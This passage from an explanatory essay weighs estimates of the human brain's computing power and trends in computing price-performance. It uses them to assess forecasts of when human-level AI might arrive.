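More recent models of the retina suggest much higher figures. Researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina's output cells send to the brain. Carlsmith estimated that running such networks for a whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He gave these results little weight because the networks reproduce exact trains of spikes, which may be much harder than extracting the useful information from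 an image, and because nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large.

Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOPs per image, so at the human pace of ten images per second it needs 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much larger the network would have to be to see as well as a person. Different guesses gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he called the inputs "very made-up". He compared the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question that more data alone would not answer.

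### Counting spikes at synapses

The most common method starts from the brain's parts:

operations per second = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

For example, in a 1998 calculation that Carlsmith quotes, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second.

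The firing rate is the least reliable of these inputs. Each spike takes energy, and in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used this fact to estimate that neurons in the cortex fire only 0.16 times per second on average. He calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but they cannot all sustain that rate. With Bostrom's other inputs, an average of 1 spike per second gives 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and an average of 0.1 gives 2.5 × 10^14.

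Carlsmith's own calculation assumed that the brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses and that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. One FLOP per spike is enough if all that matters is that the spike adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. He allowed up to 100 FLOPs per spike in case other details matter too. For example, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that modelling this takes 40 FLOPs.

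The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The number of synapses and the firing rate each account for a factor of 10 in that range, and the number of FLOPs per spike accounts for a factor of 100. Better counts of synapses and spikes would therefore remove only half of the uncertainty, measured in orders of magnitude. Removing the other half requires knowing which details of a synapse affect what the brain can do.

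A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. This takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron with the simplest artificial units, and about a million with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents across a neuron's membrane. For 10^11 neurons, these figures again give 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that learning would fit within the same range, though he considered it one of the largest uncertainties. He expected other signals, such as those from glial cells, to add little. Even if each glial cell needed as much computing as a neuron, the total would probably be less than twice as large.

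These estimates assume that a computer needs to update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, simulating the same 10^14 to 10^15 synapses takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The required computing power rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 solely because of how the simulation is programmed.

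### Why some estimates are far higher

Estimates above 10^17 mostly come from including more detail. In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that simulating an individual personality could take up to 10^19 calculations per second, because he allowed 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions within dendrites. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate one cortical neuron, and it needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calculated that if every neuron in the brain needed a network of that size, the total would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

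In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 operations per second, treating each neuron as a small neural network. He criticised Kurzweil for relying on outdated neuroscience that treated the brain's connections as passive cables. He considered his figure a lower bound because it left out most of the chemistry inside neurons. He concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century.

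Dettmers's estimate has two weaknesses. He lists about 10 trillion synapses in the adult brain, but his averages of 25,000 synapses per neuron in the cerebellum and roughly 10,000 in the cerebrum imply more than 100 times as many. He also attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. A few people are born without one. Some of them have severe impairments, but others have nearly normal intelligence, according to reports that Carlsmith cites. If those reports are right, much of what people mean by thinking doesn't require most of the 10^21 operations, although skills such as surgery may well depend on the cerebellum.

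Adding detail to a model neuron need not add much computation, either. Carlsmith gives the example of a model neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through a simple function, which takes 1,010 FLOPs. Dividing the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each with its own function, raises the total to only 1,120. The increase could be much larger in a model that otherwise calculates only when spikes arrive, because the branches might need updating all the time.

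In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the computing power needed to emulate a brain depends heavily on the level of detail. An emulation would need 10^15 FLOP/s if it modelled only the combined activity of populations of neurons, 10^18 if it modelled individual spiking neurons, 10^25 if it tracked the brain's metabolism, and 10^43 if it followed the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people seemed to expect the necessary level to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, two levels whose estimates differ by a factor of ten million. The people who attend such a workshop are also not a random sample of neuroscientists.

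Counting parts can also produce a figure that is much too high. Carlsmith showed this by applying the method to Nvidia's V100, an AI chip whose workings engineers understand. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. An investigator who did not know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick, for a total of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. The investigator would have counted each transistor as performing its own operation, when many transistors work together on each one.

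Nobody knows whether counting synapses involves a similar mistake. It might, because in recordings the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten underlying patterns, so a program might need to track the patterns rather than the cells. The count could also be too low, if synapses or dendrites perform calculations that neuroscientists have not yet recognised. Carlsmith found the reasons to expect a lower figure more persuasive, but he noted that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that less would fail.

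### Limits from energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so we can estimate the most operations it could perform per second by dividing its power by the estimated energy each operation uses. Merkle applied this method to nerve impulses. He calculated that sending an impulse one millimetre along a nerve fibre takes at least 5 × 10^-15 joules. If the brain spent 10 watts on this, its impulses could travel a combined total of at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second.

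Merkle needed to know how far apart synapses are to convert distance into operations. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time a signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres and can pass at most 100 synapses, since each one delays it by about a millisecond. He therefore assumed one synapse per millimetre, which gives 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. This assumption is rough because it uses the maximum number of synapses on one route as the average for the whole brain. Merkle combined this result with his estimates from the retina and from counting synapses, and put the brain's raw power between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

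A more general limit comes from physics. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. When a computer resets a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1, two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall in this way, so the computer has to release heat to its surroundings. The minimum for each bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, and so:

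20 watts ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules per bit) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second

Sandberg published a slightly higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016. He took the minimum energy at body temperature to be 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which comes from using the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the correct natural logarithm. With either logarithm, the limit is close to 10^22.

Ordinary FLOPs erase bits. For example, multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform about 10^21 such multiplications per second. Today's multiplier circuits erase hundreds of bits per multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10^19.

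Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but it does not by itself limit how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain. The brain may not work by ordinary FLOPs, and computing does not always require erasing information. A machine that adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum has lost no information, because it can recover the other number by subtraction. In theory, any computation can use reversible steps like this.

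The brain's energy use makes the limit credible. Carlsmith reports that a typical spike in the cortex releases at least 10 billion times as much energy as Landauer's minimum for one bit. Even one molecule of ATP, which supplies cells with energy, releases more than 30 times the minimum, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second. If every useful operation takes at least one molecule, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce it, then 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s is enough. Nearly reversible computing would require parts that waste almost no energy, unlike warm, noisy cells that send signals by letting chemicals drift across gaps. Matching what people can do is therefore very unlikely to require figures such as 10^25 or 10^43 FLOP/s, although a simulation that tracked the brain's chemistry might still need them.

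### Comparing communication

A computer also has to move information between its parts, and some researchers have tried to estimate the brain's computing power from how much information it moves. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's project, roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A V100 moves at least ten times as much over both. If the brain compares with the V100 in computing as it does in moving information, its computing power should not exceed the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

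The same reasoning gives a very different answer when applied to memory. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synaptic strengths would take the memory of about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers rather than relying on a single chip. These machines perform about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every connection they can follow per second in a standard test. Treating each spike at a synapse as one connection followed, AI Impacts estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Both methods assume that the same trade-offs shaped brains and computers, and Carlsmith put little weight on either.

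The table sets the main estimates side by side. Their units differ, since some authors counted computer instructions and others counted FLOPs or bits.

| Source | What the figure is based on | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle | The retina, synapses and the energy of nerve impulses | 10^13 to 10^16 |
| Moravec | Robot vision programs, scaled up from the retina | 10^14 |
| Bostrom (1998) | Bits arriving at synapses | 10^17 |
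| Carlsmith | Spikes at synapses, firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| AI Impacts | Communication in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | Networks that predict the retina's spikes, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Simulating an individual personality | 10^19 |
| Dettmers | Treating each neuron as a small neural network | 10^21 |
| Landauer's principle | The most bits that 20 watts could erase | 7 × 10^21 |
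| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Emulation, from populations of neurons to single molecules | 10^15 to 10^43 |

Several sources in the table give figures around 10^15 or 10^16, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Most of them multiply the number of synapses by the spike rate, so if that method is wrong, all the estimates that use it are wrong.

### Is there a single number to find?

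A deeper objection is that the brain may have no particular number of operations per second. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a bridge. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only existing bridge is made of steel. Bricks can make a bridge, but there is no answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to until the builder says what the bricks have to match, such as the load the bridge carries, its weight or its shape.

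Carlsmith found four things that people might mean by the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. The simplest is the smallest number that would let a computer perform the same tasks by any method. This number presumably exists, but the brain is a poor guide to it, because the amount of computing the brain uses for a task can be very different from the amount the task needs. Moravec estimated that a person doing sums carries out less than one computer instruction per second, but that imitating the whole brain would take 10^14.

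People might instead mean the number of operations per second needed to perform the tasks the way the brain does. They then have to say how closely a program must resemble the brain. It could divide its work between two halves as the brain does and be completely unlike a brain within each half, or it could copy every ion channel. Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 10^15 to 10^43 is so wide because it covers many degrees of resemblance. Neuroscientists could discover which details affect behaviour, but that wouldn't settle how much resemblance a forecaster should require.

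A third meaning is the computing power of a human-level system that people could find, through engineering or by training a network. This meaning matters most for forecasting, but the amount depends on the skill, data and methods of the people searching, and no one can learn about those by studying neurons.

Finally, someone might want a figure like the one on a computer's specification sheet. A chip's designers decide what counts as one of its operations, but nobody has done this for the brain. In the brain, far more ion channels open and close each second than spikes cross synapses, and either event could count as an operation. Carlsmith thought it might be better to ask what a perfectly skilled programmer could get the brain to do, but it is hard to distinguish programming a brain from rebuilding it.

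A weaker form of premise 2 of the argument from computing power can avoid this objection. It requires only that some finite amount of computing would be enough to do what people do, not that this amount be an exact equivalent of the brain. Carlsmith chose to ask how much would be enough. If a bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build another one, though a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, if a faithful enough model of the brain runs on 10^15 FLOP/s, the minimum for human-level performance is no more than that and could be much less. Christiano suspected that for some tasks it would not be much less, because the brain may already be close to the best possible design for them.

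In 2020, a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and performed 10^14 FLOP/s, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Existing machines were therefore already fast enough to meet the estimates that Carlsmith found most plausible. He did not conclude that human-level AI was near, because someone still had to create the software, and training a system takes far more computation than running it.

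FLOP/s also don't measure how much data a computer can store or how quickly it can deliver that data to its processors, which sit idle without the data they need. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a model the size of a human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes required to store its synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step.

Moravec also estimated that the brain's synapses hold about 100 million megabytes, at one byte per synapse, and noted that computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. If that ratio held, a machine as fast as the brain would also have roughly as much memory. The V100 matches his estimate of the brain's speed, if one FLOP counts as one instruction, but its own memory is only about one three-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

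### How much does a large error matter?

Kurzweil's reply that errors of several orders of magnitude hardly matter can be tested by calculating the delay they would cause. If the true requirement is *E* times the estimate, and computing power doubles every *T* years, the delay is *T* × log₂ *E* years. A millionfold error takes about 20 doublings to overcome, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Moravec reported that computing power per dollar doubled every two years in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and every year by the late 1990s. At those rates, a millionfold error would cause a delay of 20 to 40 years, moving Moravec's forecast of brain-like power for $1,000 from the 2020s to between the 2040s and the 2060s.

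This is a strong reply to most of the disputes about biology. Carlsmith's main range, from 10^13 to 10^17, spans about 13 doublings, or 13 to 27 years. Replacing Moravec's 10^14 with Dettmers's 10^21 adds about 23 doublings. Spending more can also make up for an error. If cost rises in proportion to computing power, someone who can spend $1 billion reaches a given speed 20 doublings before someone who can spend $1,000. An error that delays the cheap human-level machine by decades might therefore delay the first one by much less.

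Vinge worried that hardware might level off too soon. If growth stopped after ten of the twenty doublings needed, computers would remain about 1,000 times too slow. A gradual slowdown would also cause a long delay. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, twenty doublings take about 115 years instead of 40. The larger the error, the further into the future the forecaster has to assume the trend will hold.

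The reply also assumes that there is one correct figure, which someone has merely got wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest and highest figures are about 93 doublings apart, or 93 to 186 years at one to two years per doubling. These figures are for simulating the brain at different levels of detail, so a forecaster has to choose a level before calculating a date. Someone who wants only enough computing power to perform human tasks can ignore the highest figures, and for that purpose the reply works well. It works much less well for forecasting when people will build such a machine, because the computing power they need will depend on the methods they have discovered by then, which can't be predicted from improvements in hardware.

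## Has computing power grown as forecast, and can the growth continue?

According to Premise 1 of the argument from computing power, the amount of computing a dollar buys grows exponentially. It still does, though more slowly than Kurzweil expected. People often call this growth Moore's law, but they also use the name for growth in the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of a single processor, and the total computing used in the largest AI projects. That total has grown much faster than the other three quantities, mainly because companies have spent more on these projects.

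### Four growth rates

According to Nvidia's specifications, its largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012, and its 2024 chip, the B200, has 208 billion. The number has doubled about every two and a half years, slightly slower than Moore's law. But the B200 is two pieces of silicon joined, and the number of transistors per piece has doubled only about every three years.

The speed of a single processor has almost stopped growing. The fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 billion clock ticks per second in 2004 and run at about 6 billion today. They also do more work per tick, but their speed no longer grows as rapidly as it did in the 1980s and 1990s.

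Improvement in price-performance slowed and then partly recovered. AI Impacts found that graphics chips and similar processors were taking 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper per operation, so their performance per dollar doubled every three to five years. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated that the performance per dollar of AI chips, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, when buyers began to switch to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

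The computing used by the largest AI projects has grown fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It is now about 10,000 times what it was in 2020.

### Which forecasts came true?

Moravec expected a machine with the brain's computing power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. To test this, we need to know how many operations per second $1,000 buys. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, so that a chip doesn't look better merely because it handles shorter numbers. On this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. AI programs often use 16-bit numbers, which gives:

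1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 16 ≈ 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar

8.8 × 10^10 × 1,000 = 8.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000

Moravec's 1997 forecast was right if we use his own estimate of the brain's speed. He put it at 10^14 instructions per second, which is about 4.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at the rate of roughly 2.3 instructions per FLOP that Grace (2015) used in an earlier check of the forecast. $1,000 bought slightly less than that speed at the start of 2023 and twice that speed at the end of 2025.

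At the same price, other estimates of the brain give very different results:

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost of the chips at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 4.3 × 10^13 | $500 |
| Carlsmith's most plausible figure | 10^15 | $11,000 |
| Kurzweil's usual figure | 10^16 | $114,000 |
| Kurzweil, for simulating a personality | 10^19 | $114 million |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | $11 billion |

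These prices cover only the chips, assume that they run at peak speed, and leave out most of the memory. Moravec's forecast was right about speed but not about memory, since the 100 million megabytes in his estimate would have cost about $300,000 at the mid-2025 price of roughly $3 per gigabyte. Hard disks are far cheaper but too slow to keep a fast processor supplied with data.

Kurzweil's dates were too early even for computing speed. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, and one cent to buy as much around 2037. In early 2023, $1,000 bought about 3.5 × 10^13, nearly 300 times less. If growth continues at 49 per cent a year, $1,000 will buy 10^16 in about 2037, when the price will be 100,000 times higher than he expected. The main reason is that he assumed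 faster growth, writing in Scientific American that computer speed per unit cost was doubling every year.

An earlier forecast, made by Kurzweil in 1992, missed by more. He expected a personal computer built from artificial neurons to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2012, because he thought the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, quadrupling total power. The number of elements did grow, but their speed stopped increasing much.

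### Heat and the size of atoms

Engineers had predicted trouble in shrinking chips long before it came. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on chips were about 3 micrometres wide, experts warned that heat, impurities and interference between wires would soon stop progress, but the industry solved all these problems. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, when details were approaching 0.1 micrometres. Moravec expected these to be wrong too, because laboratories already had replacements for the ordinary transistor.

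This time the warning about heat was partly right. Until about 2005, chip makers benefited from a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described in 1974. The power a transistor uses as it switches is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor *k*, they can divide *C* and *V* by *k* and multiply *f* by *k*. Each transistor then uses 1/*k*² as much power. Since *k*² times as many fit in the same area, the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

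The rule failed when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off. With *V* fixed, the same change leaves the power of each transistor unchanged, so the heat from each square millimetre grows by *k*², doubling if transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4. Chip makers therefore held clock speeds nearly steady and put more processors side by side.

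Using many processors in parallel speeds up only work that can be divided among them. If 5 per cent of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. Training a neural network divides well because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of small processors can do at once.

The size of atoms sets another limit. The thinnest parts of today's most advanced transistors are about 5 nanometres thick, which is about 20 atoms, since neighbouring silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart. Engineers could halve that thickness about four more times before reaching a single atom. Other parts of a transistor are larger and have more room to shrink. The alternatives Moravec hoped for, such as transistors that work with single electrons, have not replaced silicon. Kurzweil hoped for chips with thousands of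 layers, and memory manufacturers have made a modest start by stacking about a dozen chips.

### Do all exponentials become S-curves?

The physicist Theodore Modis made a more general objection, that no growth in nature stays exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, described growth with the logistic function:

*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*α*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the midpoint and *α* sets the steepness. Early growth is almost exponential. When the quantity reaches a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 15 per cent, the point at which Modis assumed most people would notice it.

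Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth ends. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarked in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knows every apparent exponential is really some other curve. The dispute is about when the growth will end. The data for a trend that still looks exponential would be almost the same whether it had reached 10 per cent of its ceiling, with tenfold growth to come, or 0.1 per cent, with thousandfold growth to come.

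Modis tried to settle this by assuming that a trend cannot seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling. From several examples, he concluded that the ceiling is at most 14 times the level at which a trend starts to matter. Price-performance has already exceeded this limit. Computers were already seriously affecting society by 2016, and Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch that year.

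His specific forecasts were also too low. He predicted, based on Intel's chips, that the number of transistors per processor would grow at most eightfold, but the number on Nvidia's largest chips has grown 29-fold since 2012, or 15-fold per piece of silicon. He predicted that internet use would level off at 72 per cent in the United States and 33 per cent outside the US and the European Union, though he expected a later wave of growth in poorer countries. More than 90 per cent of Americans are now online, as are about three quarters of people worldwide.

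Modis had a better answer to Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. A series of S-curves can form one large S-curve. In his model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter as it nears its ceiling. Kurzweil took the shorter life of each successive computing technology as a sign of acceleration, but under this model it could be a sign that the whole series is nearing its limit. The model can't be used to estimate how high the ceiling is unless one already knows that the large curve is an S.

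Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. He grouped 128 historical events into 14 milestones, assumed they were equally important, and used the time between each milestone and the next to calculate how much complexity each one added. The resulting curve peaks at about the present and places the next milestone around 2050. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the peak depends on which recent events count as milestones. Adding the smartphone between the internet and AI would make change appear to accelerate.

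### Dettmers on the limits of chips

Dettmers made a more concrete case in "Why AGI Will Not Happen", an essay of December 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI.) He argued that computing involves both performing operations and moving data to where the operations happen. Smaller transistors make operations much more efficient, but they improve data movement less, and moving data takes longer the further it has to travel. Most of a modern chip's area already goes to memory. Engineers could easily build a chip that performed far more operations per second, but it would sit idle until data arrived.

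He also claimed that graphics chips reached their best performance per cost around 2018. He attributed later gains to features that manufacturers can add only once, such as circuits dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expected improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. Since he thought that steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources, he expected scaling to last one or two more years.

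Epoch AI's figures contradict the claim about 2018. The GB300 has 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, on a measure that excludes most of the gain from using shorter numbers. But these figures use peak speeds, and Epoch AI warns that memory and the connections between chips can make real performance very different. Dettmers's point about moving data could be right even if peak speeds keep rising.

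Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Because running large language models depends heavily on how quickly chips can fetch data, the difference suggests that engineers were still finding ways around the bottleneck. The period Dettmers gave has not fully passed, but scaling showed no sign of stopping in the first year.

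Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, disputed the view that AI had reached the limits of its hardware. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak speed, and running a trained model often uses less than 10 per cent. Better software could recover some of the rest. Fu also pointed out that developers had trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, so the effects of newer machines had yet to appear. His employer sells computing and has an interest in this conclusion, but the low utilisation does leave room for improvement, and it would also follow from Dettmers's argument.

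### Which gains can be repeated?

Most ways around these limits offer only a limited gain. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would increase useful computation fivefold, but no software will achieve all of that. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers roughly quadruples the number of operations a chip can do, but only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. Dettmers's own research found that going much below 4 bits reduces accuracy too much to justify the savings.

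AI researchers gained an improvement of about 35 times in total by moving from ordinary processors to more specialised graphics chips, according to an estimate by Neil Thompson's team reported in Synced (2020). Designers can specialise further, as Google has done with its TPU chips. In Epoch AI's figures, these give almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Part of that advantage comes from pricing, because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. Competition could reduce that profit, but this would be a one-time gain.

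By contrast, a company can keep doubling the number of chips it uses as long as it can connect, power and pay for them. Thompson's team found that the computing power behind leading AI systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, or ten million times in all. The move to graphics chips accounts for a factor of 35. Much of the remaining factor of nearly 300,000 came from running more machines for longer.

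Forecasts therefore depend heavily on which trend is extended. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum post, calculated that computing would become about 10 times cheaper by 2030 if growth stayed exponential, and about 1,000 times cheaper if growth kept accelerating as it had over the past century. At Epoch AI's rate of 49 per cent a year, computing would become about 16 times cheaper over those seven years, which is far closer to the lower forecast.

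### Power, chips and memory in 2026

The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power equals that of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the site performs about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is more than even Dettmers's estimate for one brain. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have more than twice the computing power of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

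Such sites need about a gigawatt of electricity, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Sam Altman has said he wants to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A year at that rate would add demand equal to about a tenth of current US electricity use. The supply of chips may be easier to expand. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculated that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could pay for everything that TSMC, which makes its chips, had invested in the previous three years. The industry has money for more factories, though these also take years to build.

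Memory became the most visible shortage of 2026. AI data centres use large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that feeds data to AI chips, and manufacturers have moved capacity away from the memory in ordinary computers. Kundu (2025) reported in *A $5,000 RTX 5090?* that by the end of 2025 this demand had raised memory prices so far that some memory kits for high-end servers cost more than a sports car. Industry observers warned that laptops and smartphones could become significantly more expensive in 2026.

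Prices rose much further in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* reported that memory prices had risen sixfold in 12 months. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 graphics card at $1,999 in January 2025, and by the end of that year it was selling for $2,500 to $3,500, according to Kundu. It now costs 2.5 times its launch price, so a dollar spent on the card buys 60 per cent less computing than at launch. That undoes more than two years of progress at Epoch AI's rate. The rise was not slowing either. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards had become 35 per cent more expensive in three months.

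The argument from computing power treats falling prices as a result of accumulated knowledge, but in 2026 prices rose while the technology kept improving, because demand grew faster than supply. This was a shortage rather than a physical limit, so new factories should eventually bring prices down. Data-centre chips may have become more expensive too. Kundu cited reports that Nvidia and AMD planned to charge more for them in early 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 49 per cent a year stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't reflect the 2026 price rises.

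### How much of the growth is money?

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading models grows roughly 5-fold each year, and the cost of training them grows 3.5-fold. The ratio is 1.43, close to the annual improvement in price-performance. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth in compute and cheaper computing for about one fifth.

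Moravec found that AI researchers' hardware budgets had fallen about as fast as computing got cheaper. Researchers used machines worth $10 million in the 1960s but workstations worth $10,000 by the late 1980s, so AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS for 30 years. He expected that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, because nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Companies have since spent far more than that, which gave AI projects more computing than falling prices alone would have done.

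Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long. A project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $22 trillion after eight years of 3.5-fold annual growth, which is most of the annual output of the United States. If spending levelled off and price-performance kept improving by 49 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase in training compute would take 17 years instead of four at the current rate, and a millionfold increase would take about 35 years instead of nine.

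Extrapolating from the 2020s is therefore fairly safe if human-level machines need only ten or a hundred times more computing than today's largest projects use, because companies might be able to buy that much within a few years. If the machines need a million times more, most of the increase has to come from cheaper computing, and forecasters who extend the recent growth of training compute will predict a date that is decades too early.

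## Does enough computing power produce intelligence?

By most estimates, the largest data centres can now perform more operations per second than the human brain. Whether such machines can think depends on their software, and premise 4 of the argument from computing power holds that the software will follow once the hardware exists. Many computer scientists and neuroscientists rejected this premise. Some pointed out that programming had improved very little while chips became thousands of times faster. Others argued that nobody could program a mind before scientists had explained how minds work.

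### Why faster hardware might not bring better software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) accepted that a cheap computer a million times faster than his own might exist in about 30 years, but he argued that software kept disappointing people however fast computers became. In 1990, a program on his laptop took about an hour to index his files for searching. By 2000, indexing took all night on a far faster laptop, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks.

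Lanier also gave a mathematical reason: doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem only a thousand times larger. If each extra item doubles the work, it can handle only about 20 more items.

Large programs are also what Lanier called brittle, meaning that a small fault can stop the whole program. As programs grow, programmers spend more and more effort making old parts work with new ones. Lanier joked that exponential growth in hardware would produce a "planet of helpdesks". He doubted that Moore's law could overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

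In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the obstacle to a singularity was science rather than programming, because the software would require a deep understanding of human cognition. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow the search for that understanding. The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves therefore thought a singularity by 2045, Kurzweil's date, was very unlikely.

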